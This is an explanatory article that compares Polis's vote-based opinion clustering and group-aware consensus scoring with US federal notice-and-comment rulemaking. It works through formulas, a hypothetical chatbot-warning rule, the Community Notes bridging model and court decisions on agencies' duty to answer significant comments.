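# Aggregating Public Input: Cross-Group Consensus in Polis and Reasoned Synthesis by Agencies

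## How a Polis conversation and a public comment period work

Public authorities often invite people to comment on a rule before finalizing it. They can receive thousands of responses, which someone must turn into a form that the rule's writers can use. Polis and notice-and-comment rulemaking are two established ways of doing this. Polis is an open-source web application, first developed in 2012, in which people vote on short texts written by other participants. Its software groups voters with similar opinions and identifies the texts on which the groups agree. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure for making federal regulations in the United States, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written submissions from anyone, and issues a final rule with an explanation.

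The makers of Polis call the short texts "comments", which is also the usual word for submissions to an agency. Because the two differ, *statement* here means a short text in a Polis conversation, and *comment* means a written submission to an agency.

### A Polis conversation

An organiser, such as a ministry, a newspaper or a research group, starts a conversation by writing a short description of the feedback they want. They usually add some "seed" statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who come from the organisations behind the software, describe this set-up in *Polis*. The organiser also decides what participants may do. The settings listed in *Conversation Configuration*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, include whether people can add their own statements, whether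 they can see the map of opinions, and whether they must log in before voting.

A participant who opens the link sees the prompt and one statement, and can agree, disagree or pass. The software records a pass as 0. It then shows another statement, chosen semi-randomly, with better odds for statements that are new, seem likely to win agreement, or help tell the groups apart.

Participants don't have to vote on every statement, and in a large conversation hardly anyone could. People vote between 20 and 60 times on average, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, while a conversation with thousands of participants can have 1,000 statements or more. In the largest conversation listed in the project's *FAQ*, held in Germany, over 33,000 people cast nearly 2,000,000 votes on 1,000 statements. That is about 60 votes each, so a typical participant saw about a sixteenth of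 the statements.

If the organiser allows it, anyone who thinks something is missing can submit a new statement of up to 140 characters. The Computational Democracy Project counts roughly ten voters for every person who submits a statement.

Polis has no reply button. In *Computing consensus*, a critical study, the linguistic anthropologist Connor (2026) found that Colin Megill, one of the project's founders, has explained this differently to different audiences. In a 2022 interview he argued that most people on social media read and never write, because writing takes effort. Voting takes almost none, so it draws in people who would otherwise only read. In a 2016 blog post he gave the technical reason that, without replies, the whole conversation reduces to a table of participants against statements, which is easy for machines to analyse. A third reason, given in the project's FAQ, is that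 people cannot provoke one another by replying directly.

A drawback of this design is that someone who votes against a statement cannot explain why, and its author cannot clear up a misunderstanding. Either can write another statement, but the software sends it out without linking it to the earlier one.

Organisers also moderate statements. Under the default setting, participants cannot see a new statement until the organiser approves it. The Computational Democracy Project advises organisers to reject spam, duplicates and any statement that contains more than one idea, such as one that calls for both treating opioids as a health emergency and imprisoning doctors who overprescribe. A vote on that statement would be impossible to interpret, because a voter might agree with one half and disagree with the other, so the organiser should split it and add both halves back as seed statements. Participants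 are not told whether their statements were approved. Rejected statements stay in the data file, which the project encourages organisers to publish at the end. In a conversation that runs for weeks, the organiser may also stop accepting new statements once they become repetitive, which gives people time to come back and vote on the rest.

The software produces a report from the votes, without analysing the text of the statements, and updates it as votes come in. The report maps participants by how similarly they voted and shows the opinion groups that the software found among them. It also lists the statements that distinguish each group, and the organiser can rank all the statements by how far every group agrees with them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Areas of uncertainty* describes a separate list of statements that received a "pass" from more than 30% of the people who saw them.

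*Community Voices on AI* (Civic AI Conference, 2026) reports a small example from a meeting in Oxford, where 61 attendees cast 551 votes on 20 statements about AI and community care. Polis found groups of 17, 21 and 8 people and left the other 15 ungrouped. Overall, 97% agreed that people should always be able to reach a real person when they deal with a government service, and 90% agreed that chatbot users should always be told they are not talking to a person. The statement that society should slow down on AI until it better understands the effects had 64% support overall, but 31% in one group, 79% in another and 100% in the smallest. The example gives a fair picture of the results an organiser has when voting ends, though 61 people who chose to attend a conference on civic AI tell us very little about the public at large.

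### A public comment period

Congress gives federal agencies the power to make regulations, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic procedure. The act's rulemaking provision, now section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, does not cover every rule. It exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, for instance, and lets an agency skip the public stage when it has good cause to find that stage impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

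Before the public sees a draft, the agency may talk informally with interested parties and publish an early notice requesting information, and the White House reviews drafts with large economic effects or important policy implications (Office of the Federal Register, *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process*, 2013). The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Under section 553, the notice must identify the agency's legal authority and give either the substance of the rule or a description of the issues. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. Agencies usually print the full text, with a preamble that sets out their data and reasoning. Commenters therefore respond to a specific draft and the agency's case for it, while Polis participants usually start from an open question.

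The comment period generally lasts 30 to 60 days, but it can last 180 days or more for complicated rules. Anyone may comment on any part of the proposal. The statute allows people to submit "written data, views, or arguments", which covers nearly anything in writing, and the *Commenter's Checklist* from Regulations.gov, the federal commenting website, sets no minimum or maximum length. A comment can be a single sentence from an individual or a long technical study from a trade association with its data attached. The agency collects the comments in a docket, a public online file, so later commenters can read and criticize earlier comments. Some agencies open a second period just for replies, or hold hearings, but the general procedure does not require either.

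After the deadline, the agency's staff must read all the comments, sort them by issue, judge the reasons in them and prepare a published response. This process can be called *agency synthesis*. The agency must base its decision on the rulemaking record, not on the number of comments for and against. The record consists of the comments and the scientific data, expert opinions and facts that the agency has gathered. According to the Office of the Federal Register, the agency may drop or change the rule if the record contains a persuasive criticism. A major change may require a supplemental proposal, but the agency can go straight to a final rule if the changes are minor or a "logical outgrowth" of what it had put forward for discussion.

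The final rule has two parts, the regulatory text and another preamble. Section 553 requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but modern preambles also give the facts the agency relied on, respond to major criticisms and explain why the agency rejected the alternatives. The courts are one reason for this. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements, notes in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) that judges have required agencies to show that they considered and answered any comment that raises a significant issue.

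A substantive rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Congress can still disapprove it, and people or companies it harms can sue. A court may consider whether the rule is unconstitutional or exceeds the agency's authority, whether the agency skipped a required step, and whether the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, or an abuse of discretion". If the court sets the rule aside, it usually sends the rule back to the agency, which may have to write a new justification, reopen the comment period or start again with a new proposal.

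### Informing a decision and making one

Polis collects votes on short statements and produces a map and a ranked list, while an agency writing a rule accepts documents of any length and issues a binding text with reasons. These outputs come at different stages of making a rule.

Voting in a Polis conversation does not enact anything by itself. Polis's designers, Small and colleagues, describe its output as a map "to be fed to subsequent processes". According to a description by Tom Atlee in the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, the results usually go to stakeholders, citizens or decision-makers, who discuss them and work out a response. Some conversations have influenced legislation, most famously in Taiwan.

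The list of consensus statements is not a draft either. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, told Connor that his organisation gave up on Polis after one trial because it saw no substantive connection between the statements the software reported as consensus. One trial is limited evidence, and its prompt or seed statements may have been poor. But the problem is general, because twenty statements that everybody likes can conflict with each other or leave out the hardest issues, and someone still has to write the clauses.

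A rulemaking, by contrast, produces the clauses themselves, and the resulting regulations "can carry the force and effect of law", according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). An official may still notice a serious problem missing from a Polis report while drafting. But if an agency misses one at the final stage, the faulty rule has already been issued, and correcting it takes a lawsuit or a new rulemaking.

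### An imaginary rule on chatbot warnings

Suppose a federal agency proposes a rule that any chatbot a company offers to the public must warn users before giving them medical information. To show that its chatbot complies, the company must ask it 500 standard medical questions, each in a fresh conversation, and report how many answers open with a warning.

Thousands of people dislike the idea because they think chatbots already give too many warnings. This objection fits easily into a Polis statement ("Chatbots already show me so many warnings that I have stopped reading them") or a one-line comment to the agency.

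One engineer has a different worry, that the required test cannot measure compliance. People often raise a medical question halfway through a conversation about something else, such as a recipe or a bad night's sleep, and the test contains no such conversations. A chatbot could open all 500 test answers with a warning and still give advice on drug doses without one in ordinary use. Polis would limit her to 140 characters, but in a comment to the agency she could set out the argument and attach the conversation records that support it.

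### Two different questions

The first question about either process is whether it would detect the engineer's point. Her point is a *substantive objection*, a reason that, if correct, would require the rule or its justification to change, no matter who raises it or how many people do. The second question is whether the process would lead to a *broadly acceptable rule*, a complete rule that most members of each major opinion group would accept even if it is not their first choice. A process could do well on one question and badly on the other, because answering them requires different kinds of evidence.

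Someone has to examine the test to find out whether the engineer is right. If the test does miss long conversations, the rule has a problem even if she is the only person who noticed. Ten thousand signatures under her comment would not make her right if she had misread the proposal. They would be at most a hint that her point is worth checking.

Acceptability cannot be checked in this way, because no expert can tell from the rule's text whether people will put up with the warnings. Somebody has to ask them, and has to know which groups the answers come from, because an overall figure can hide disagreement between groups. In the Oxford exercise, 49% of voters agreed that families caring for someone with a serious illness should be offered AI tools even if the tools are imperfect, but agreement was 94% in one group, 15% in another and zero in the third.

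The complaint about too many warnings falls partly under each question. Its weight as a report of annoyance depends on how many people share it and in which groups. But it also contains a factual claim, that people stop reading warnings they see too often. If that is true of these warnings, the rule may fail to protect the users it is meant for, and the agency would need to address the claim even if only one person had raised it.

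## How Polis forms opinion groups and scores consensus across them

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups using only their votes, so the organiser doesn't need to know anyone's age, party or occupation. Small and colleagues published the formulas for the grouping and the consensus score in 2021, so readers can trace a score from the raw votes to the final ranking.

### From votes to a map

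The software starts with a table that has one row for each participant and one column for each statement. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells in a large conversation stay empty.

The next steps need a number in every cell, so the software fills each gap with the average of the votes the statement received. If 60 people agreed with a statement, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, the average is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4, and everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4 in that column. The software uses these filled-in values to help place people on the map, but leaves them out when it later counts who agreed with what.

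The software also drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because these people would bunch together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues say they chose seven from experience and call it "somewhat arbitrary". This threshold can exclude many people. Nearly 2,000 took part in a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about Uber, and 1,238 remained after the organisers removed rejected statements and people with too few votes. In the Oxford exercise, participants cast about nine votes on average, so the rule may well explain why Polis left 15 of the 61 ungrouped.

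Each remaining participant is now represented by a list of numbers, one per statement. With 1,000 statements, each list is a point in 1,000 dimensions. Polis uses principal components analysis (PCA) to reduce these to two dimensions, which can be plotted. PCA subtracts each statement's average, which puts the average participant at the centre, and then finds the direction along which participants differ most, which is a weighted combination of statements. A statement gets a large weight if it divides people along the same lines as many other statements do, and almost none if everybody votes the same way on it. PCA then finds a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. A participant's two coordinates are their positions along these directions.

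Suppose a Polis conversation is about the imaginary rule on chatbot warnings, and people who want more warnings also tend to want heavier fines and more frequent tests. The map's horizontal axis will then run roughly from opponents of strict regulation to supporters. The software doesn't label the axis, so someone has to read the statements with the largest weights and work out what they have in common.

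People who voted on few statements cause a problem here. Subtracting the average turns every filled-in cell into zero, so a person with few votes has a row made up mostly of zeros and lands near the centre, however strong their views are. To correct for this, the software multiplies each participant's position by

√(C / C_p)

where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number that participant p voted on. The factor is 1 for somebody who voted on everything. In a conversation with 1,000 statements, it is about 4 for somebody who cast 60 votes and about 12 for somebody who cast seven. Small and colleagues also tested the correction without the square root, which would give factors of 17 and 143. They found it too aggressive early in a conversation, probably because it assumes that a person's first few votes predict all the rest.

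### From the map to opinion groups

An algorithm called k-means then groups people who are close together on the map. It starts with a chosen number of centres, K. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Polis runs k-means in two stages. With K set to 100, it produces a large number of small clusters, mainly to cut the amount of data needed to redraw the map when new votes arrive. It then runs k-means again on those small clusters, with K set to 2, 3, 4 and 5, and keeps the version with the best silhouette coefficient. This coefficient compares distances within groups to distances between them. For one point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own group and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's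 silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the coefficient is the average over all points. A value near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart. A value near 0 means that many points could just as well belong to the group next door.

The best K can change often, especially early on, when every new vote shifts the map. To keep the number of groups stable, the software adopts a new K only after it has come out best four times in a row.

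### What each group thinks of a statement

Having formed the groups, the software goes back to the votes that people actually cast. Let N(g,c) be the number of votes on statement c from members of group g, and let N_v(g,c) be the number of those votes that were v, which stands for agree, disagree or pass. The estimated probability that a member of the group votes v is

P_v(g,c) = (1 + N_v(g,c)) / (2 + N(g,c))

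The added 1 and 2 pull small samples towards one half. If two members of a group saw a statement and both agreed, the raw proportion is 100% but the estimate is 3/4. If 200 out of 200 agreed, the estimate is 201/202, or 99.5%. If nobody in the group has voted yet, the estimate is one half. The same default applies to disagreeing and to passing, so the three estimates for an unseen statement add up to 1.5. The total can exceed 1 because Polis estimates each response as a separate yes-or-no proportion rather than as a share of a whole.

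Polis includes passes in the denominator when it estimates a group's agreement with a statement. A group in which 70% agree and 30% pass therefore gets the same estimate as a group in which 70% agree and 30% disagree. An organiser who wants to know whether people oppose a statement or just don't understand it has to look at the passes separately.

Polis uses these estimates to find the statements that set a group apart. The *representativeness* of a statement for group g is

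R_v(g,c) = P_v(g,c) / P_v(ḡ,c)

where ḡ stands for everyone outside the group. A value of 1 means that members of the group are no more likely than others to cast that vote, and a value of 4 means that they are four times as likely. (Small and colleagues call this an odds ratio, but it divides one probability by another, and not one set of odds by another.) When the software picks statements to describe a group, it multiplies R by a test statistic that grows as the difference becomes harder to put down to chance. Otherwise a lopsided result from five or six voters might come out on top. It looks for statements that the group is unusually likely to agree with, and falls back on those it is unusually likely to reject only if it finds none.

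### Group-aware consensus

To find common ground, Polis multiplies the groups' estimated probabilities of agreement:

C(c) = P_agree(g₁,c) × P_agree(g₂,c) × … × P_agree(g_K,c)

Small and colleagues call the result *group-aware consensus*. It can be read as the estimated chance that people picked at random, one from each group, would all agree with the statement.

Suppose 100 people take part in the conversation about chatbot warnings, and Polis finds a group of 80 who mostly want strict rules and a group of 20 who mostly don't. Everyone votes on both of these statements:

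- Statement X: "A chatbot should open every medical answer with a warning." In the large group 76 people agree, and in the small group 4 do.
- Statement Y: "A chatbot should give one warning, before its first medical answer in a conversation." In the large group 56 people agree, and in the small group 14 do.

For Statement X, the estimates are 77/82 = 0.939 and 5/22 = 0.227, and their product is 0.21. For Statement Y, they are 57/82 = 0.695 and 15/22 = 0.682, and their product is 0.47. Statement X has 80 supporters and Statement Y has 70, but Statement Y scores more than twice as high and ranks first.

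Statement X scores higher than Statement Y on representativeness for the large group. Members of that group are 0.939 / 0.227 = 4.1 times as likely as the others to agree with Statement X, so Polis could use it to describe the group. For Statement Y the ratio is 1.02, so it is useless for telling the groups apart.

Each group contributes one factor to the product, whatever its size. If seven of Statement Y's 14 supporters in the small group changed their minds, its score would fall from 0.47 to 0.25. In the large group, it would take about 27 of its 56 supporters to cause the same drop, so one vote in the small group counts for about four in the large one. Small and colleagues present this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. It does stop a large group from giving a statement a high score on its own, but it protects only minorities that the software has recognised as groups.

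The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with estimated 80% agreement in every group scores 0.8² = 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.8⁵ = 0.33 if there are five. Scores are therefore not comparable across conversations with different numbers of groups. Taking the Kth root of the product would give 0.8 in both cases, but the published formula does not include this step.

Statements with few votes need care. With two groups, a statement that nobody has seen gets one half from each and scores 0.25, which is higher than Statement X's score after 100 votes. If two people in each group see a new statement and all four agree, it scores 0.75² ≈ 0.56, more than Statement Y. The score comes without a margin of error, so an organiser who sorts statements by it should check how many votes each one has before announcing a consensus.

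### Comparison with majority, average and worst-off group

Group-aware consensus is one of several ways to rank statements once the groups are known. An organiser could instead count each statement's supporters, average its approval across the groups without weighting by group size, or use its approval in the group that likes it least. Economists and philosophers call the last rule *maximin* because it maximises the minimum.

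Two more statements show how the rules can give different results. Statement V would require companies to publish how often their chatbots' medical answers carry a warning, and Statement W would require them to report every case of harmful advice. The last three columns use the smoothed estimates.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall support | Mean of the groups | Lowest group | Group-aware consensus |
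|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| V | 78 | 11 | 89% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| W | 80 | 9 | 89% | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Statement Y ranks last by overall support and first by maximin. Polis ranks it second, behind Statement V, because V's near-unanimous support in the large group makes up for its bare majority in the small one. The main difference is that Polis uses a product, which lets stronger support in one group partly offset weaker support in another, while maximin uses a minimum, which never does.

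The mean of the groups allows even more compensation, and ranks Statement W above Statement Y although most of the small group doesn't support W. With two groups, if m is the mean of the two estimates and d is half the gap between them, the product is (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d². Group-aware consensus is therefore the square of the mean minus a penalty for division that grows with the square of the gap. The penalty is almost zero for Statement Y and 0.13 for Statement X, which lowers X's score from 0.34 to 0.21.

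None of these rules is mathematically the correct one. Maximin suits a decision that any one group could wreck, although it lets the most reluctant group determine the ranking. The product suits a search for statements that are popular in nearly every group, but barely half of one group may support its top result, so an organiser who reports that result as "what every group wants" could mislead readers.

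### The bridging score in Community Notes

Polis and Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), both use *bridging*, which means ranking items by the approval they get from people who usually disagree. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, find that both systems assume a statement represents a collective if people who are otherwise dissimilar endorse it. They call this the "bridging hypothesis". Community Notes built on Polis's methodology, according to Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, but its arithmetic is quite different.

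Contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. A statistical model predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, a 2026 study of the algorithm, explains the terms. The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the model infers from the ratings. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain, and it determines whether the public sees the note. A note gets the label "Currently Rated Helpful" if i_n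 is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a study that ran the open-source code.

The software fits the model by looking for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, with an added penalty for large values. The same study gives the penalty weight as 0.15 for i_u and i_n but only 0.03 for the viewpoint factors. Explaining a pattern through viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it through helpfulness, so i_n rises mostly when a note gets approval that viewpoint can't explain.

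As a simplified example using the statements from the table, suppose the 80 people all sit at +1 on the viewpoint scale and the 20 people all sit at −1, with μ and i_u set to zero and the penalties ignored. Statement X has raw approval of 95% in the first group and 20% in the second. The model matches these rates exactly with i_n = 0.575 and f_n = 0.375, since 0.575 + 0.375 = 0.95 and 0.575 − 0.375 = 0.20. Statement Y has 70% approval in both groups, so i_n is 0.70 and f_n is zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes the same calculation as subtracting the part of each rating that comes from the rater's leniency and viewpoint, then averaging what is left.

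Group size does not affect this calculation, just as it does not in Polis. But in this simplified case, i_n is the mean of the two sides' approval rates, not their product. Statement W, with 100% and 45% approval, scores 0.725 and ranks above Statement Y, while Polis ranks Y above W. The real model has penalties and many raters at different points on the scale, so these values can't be compared with the 0.40 threshold. They do show that two bridging systems can rank the same statements differently from the same votes.

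Community Notes also uses extra rules alongside the formula. Community Notes (2025) documents several versions of the model, each applied to a different subset of the ratings, such as those from a set of countries or on one topic. A rule added in February 2025 labels a note unhelpful if raters on both sides mostly reject it. The rule requires at least three raters from each side, an average helpfulness of 0.4 or less on each side, and a mean of those two averages of 0.3 or less.

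Community Notes places raters on a continuous scale, so it has to choose a number of dimensions rather than a number of groups. It uses one. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X says it did this "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Goyal and colleagues defend the choice on two grounds: a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress, and a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, which is too little to estimate a complicated position. However, the evidence from Congress concerns professional politicians in a two-party system, so it is no reason to expect that a town's residents will split along one line over traffic, housing and broadband.

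The two systems also treat people with few votes or ratings in opposite ways. Community Notes pulls a new rater's position towards zero, treating the person as neutral until more ratings arrive. Goyal and colleagues consider this both a strength and a weakness, because raters who look neutral have the most effect on the estimate of a note's quality. Polis ignores people with fewer than seven votes and pushes others with few votes away from the centre.

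### How far the groups can be trusted

According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, there is "no one 'right way'" to detect opinion groups in a conversation. The page describes k-means as very old, simple and "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find" compared with newer techniques, but Polis keeps it because its results are relatively predictable and easy to interpret. K-means works best when people form compact clusters. If opinions are spread evenly across the map, it still divides them into groups, and two people on either side of a boundary may have more in common with each other than with people at the far ends of their own groups.

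Polis also can't report that a population has no groups. The software tries values of K from 2 to 5, so it always finds at least two. If the division is shallow, it has little effect on the consensus ranking, because both groups will give most statements similar approval and the product will roughly follow overall support. But anyone who reads the report as evidence of two camps could be badly misled. The statistics for representative statements can identify the statements that separate the groups most, but they can't establish that the groups existed before the algorithm drew them. Polis forms groups out of people who voted differently and then tests whether the groups voted differently, so a large difference is close to guaranteed.

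The choice between two groups and three can change which statement wins. Suppose the group of 80 in the example splits into two groups of 40, each voting in the same proportions as the whole. Statement Y's score falls from 0.47 to 0.33, while Statement W's falls only from 0.45 to 0.43. Statement W now ranks higher, although no votes have changed. Every group counts equally, so a body of opinion gains influence when the algorithm splits it in two. Giving groups equal weight is therefore fair only if the division into groups is sensible.

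A minority can also disappear inside a larger group. Suppose ten people in the group of 80 reject a statement that the other 70 accept, perhaps because they use screen readers and the proposed warning would interrupt every answer. The estimate for the group drops from 0.99 to 0.87, and the statement's score falls by about 12%. If the same ten people made up half of the group of 20, they would cut the score almost in half. Which group they are placed in depends on whether they also differ from their neighbours on many other statements, because one shared problem will hardly move them on the map.

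Reducing the votes to two dimensions also loses information. In the Uber conversation, the horizontal dimension captured 22% of the variance in the votes and the vertical dimension 6.2%, so the map leaves out almost 72%. Some of that is surely noise, such as careless votes and personal quirks, which no method should be expected to sort into groups. But some could be real disagreement on a third or fourth subject. K-means groups people by their positions on the two-dimensional map, so it can't account for those differences. Two people could be close together on the map and in the same group, yet firmly disagree on a question that the map leaves out.

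Missing votes distort the positions further. The correction for people with few votes uses the share of statements a person has voted on to estimate how much of the disagreement their votes have covered. This would be reasonable if everyone saw a random selection, but Polis favours statements that help to place people on the map. A person's first votes therefore cover more of the disagreement than the correction assumes, and it can push that person too far out. Small and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their handling of missing data as "somewhat ad hoc". They add that the method does not adjust for statements with few votes, and that early statements collect more votes than late ones. The map may therefore depend more on statements written by the organiser and the first participants than on later ones.

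They also reported a bug and said that a future release would fix it. The software counted statements that the organiser had rejected as if every participant had voted on them. In a heavily moderated conversation, this brought the correction factor close to 1 for everyone, which left people with few votes near the centre.

The number of people and statements also matters. Small and colleagues put the lower limit for the method at dozens of people and tens of statements, and the Oxford exercise, with 61 people and 20 statements, was close to it. Its smallest group had eight members. Even if all eight vote on a statement, each vote changes the group's estimate by a tenth, and that estimate is one of the three factors in the score.

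### Changes since 2021

The Computational Democracy Project's documentation still describes much the same method. *Clustering Algorithms* names k-means as the main algorithm for finding opinion groups, and *Opinion Groups* says that the silhouette coefficient is used to choose the number of groups. The project is trying out newer techniques for analysis after a conversation, but it says it is unlikely to add them to the live software without carefully considering the trade-offs.

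Polis's code has changed more than its documentation. Its developers have been moving the mathematics from the original Clojure code to Python, using the Clojure version as the reference. That version keeps the probability formula from 2021 but handles small conversations more flexibly than the paper describes. It lowers the seven-vote minimum for entering the clustering if there are fewer than seven statements, and it admits the most active voters if fewer than 15 people qualify. During the move, the Python version sometimes produced a different number of groups from the same votes and put different people in them. Some of these differences came from details as small as the vote minimum, and the developers are correcting the differences one at a time.

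An organiser can check how much these details matter in a particular conversation. The exported data contain all the votes, so an analyst can repeat the grouping with a different K, a third dimension or a different minimum number of votes, then rank the statements again. A statement that stays near the top each time has support that doesn't depend on how the software grouped the participants. If a statement drops several places when two groups become three, the organiser should look at the votes behind it before calling it a consensus.

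## Why agencies weigh reasons and do not count comments

A Polis statement ranks high when enough people in every opinion group agree with it. A federal agency, however, can adopt a rule that nearly every commenter opposed, as long as it has the legal power, considers the reasons in the comments and answers the important ones. In *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the public that "The comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. It advises people to cite the passage they object to, support their claims with data or relevant experience, and suggest an alternative that would meet the same goal.

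### The legal basis

The Administrative Procedure Act does not mention majorities. Section 553(c) requires the agency to consider "the relevant matter presented" in the comments before it writes the statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and section 706 bans arbitrary or capricious decisions. Neither section expressly requires agencies to reply to comments; judges developed that duty. Mendelson (2011) explains in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* that judges reviewing a rule often look for a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made. If a commenter has given a good reason to doubt that connection and the agency has not replied, the judge has no explanation to assess.

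For decades, courts treated the duty to respond as part of this check on arbitrariness, according to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*. In 2015, the Supreme Court instead presented the response as a step that the act requires, much like publishing the notice. It wrote in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments received during the period for public ...". That sentence comes from the Court's summary of the ordinary procedure. In the case itself, the Court held that an agency need not take comments before it changes its interpretation of an existing regulation.

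The change could matter in a close case. If the duty to respond is only part of the check on arbitrariness, an unanswered comment counts against a rule to the extent that it makes the decision look unreasonable. If the duty is procedural, the agency has skipped a required step even if the rule is sensible. A challenger can still lose, because section 706 also requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", which in practice means overlooking mistakes that made no difference.

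The purpose of public comment is to give an agency the chance to "avoid errors and make a more informed decision", according to a 2019 Supreme Court decision that the Administrative Conference of the United States quotes. Counting supporters does little to help an agency find its errors.

In June 1987, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected an argument based on the number of comments in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required factories that wanted a permit to discharge waste into rivers to list the toxic pollutants they used or manufactured, including those they didn't plan to release. Industry groups pointed out that companies and trade associations had filed a large volume of comments against the requirement, on behalf of thousands of dischargers. Several states, one environmental group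 and the EPA's own enforcement staff supported it. The court replied in a footnote that rulemaking is not a process in which "the majority of commenters prevail by sheer weight of numbers". It added that the number and length of comments, "without more", have no bearing on whether the record contains enough evidence for the rule.

In this footnote, the judges held that a majority of comments could not settle whether the evidence supported the rule. People often quote it as a general ban on counting, but the judges did not hold that an agency must ignore how many people object. Similarly, in *U.S. Cellular Corp. v. FCC*, a 2001 decision that Mendelson cites, the agency had "no obligation" to take the approach that most commenters wanted. These decisions let an agency disagree with the majority and leave open whether it may give the majority some weight.

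In the 1987 case, industry's reasons had more effect than the number of companies that commented. An earlier version of the rule would have made factories predict which toxic pollutants they might use over the next five years. After companies complained about the burden, the EPA dropped the prediction and allowed permit officials to waive or modify the remaining requirement where it was "unduly burdensome". The court relied on both changes when it rejected the claim that the final version was unreasonable. It upheld substantially all of the permit regulations at issue, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987).

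### What makes a comment significant

An agency has to answer only significant comments. The usual test for significance comes from a footnote in *Home Box Office v. FCC*, a 1977 D.C. Circuit decision that Mendelson quotes. A comment is significant if it raises a point that would be relevant to the agency's decision if true, and that would require a change in the proposed rule if adopted. The commenter must also disclose the factual or policy basis for the point. The agency can leave a purely speculative comment unanswered, because there has to be "some basis for thinking a position taken in opposition to the agency is true".

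In the imaginary rulemaking on chatbot warnings, the agency would not need to reply to a comment that reads "This test is useless". It would need to reply to the engineer's comment about long conversations, because the flaw she describes would require a change to the test and she attaches records that the agency can check. Even a careful argument for banning medical chatbots altogether would be irrelevant to the rule if Congress had authorised the agency only to require warnings.

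The legal test for whether a comment is significant is close to the definition of a substantive objection, but it also depends partly on how well the commenter explained the point. If another engineer spots the same flaw but writes only that she doubts the test will work on real users, the agency could probably ignore her comment without breaking the law, even though the flaw is just as serious. An agency must also sometimes reply to a detailed comment that turns out to be wrong, though it may only need to say that the commenter misread the data.

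Some statutes require commenters to be more precise. Under the Clean Air Act, a court may consider only objections that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. This requirement is meant to let the agency correct the rule or explain its disagreement, and to let other people add evidence on either side. Judges may apply the phrase strictly, as in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009). The EPA had issued a rule on when it would disregard air pollution readings caused by exceptional events, such as natural disasters. The rule defined a natural event as one in which human activity plays "little or no direct causal role". The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that including "little" was unlawful because an event with any human cause is not natural. The EPA answered that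 nobody had raised this objection in time.

The NRDC pointed to its nine-page, single-spaced comment letter, which contained the sentence "A natural event is one that is not the result of human activity". Two of the three judges found this inadequate. They read the passage as a complaint about the EPA's separate suggestion that clean-up work after a disaster might count as an exceptional event. The letter did not quote the disputed part of the definition or identify its section. A citation or a description might have been enough, the judges wrote, but a looser standard would expose agencies to "verbal traps", in which a challenger finds an obscure remark in the record and complains that nobody answered it.

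Judge Rogers disagreed. She thought the sentence had given the EPA fair warning, and she cited earlier decisions that required notice only of "the general substance of the complaint". Her reading seems more natural if the aim is to catch errors, since an official who took the sentence seriously would have had to ask whether the definition fitted it. The majority's reading is easier on officials with thousands of pages to read, but it means an agency can escape review of a possibly valid objection because the commenter did not point to the right line. The commenter here was a national organisation that litigates regularly, and someone writing a first comment from home is much more likely to make that mistake.

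### Rules that failed because of unanswered comments

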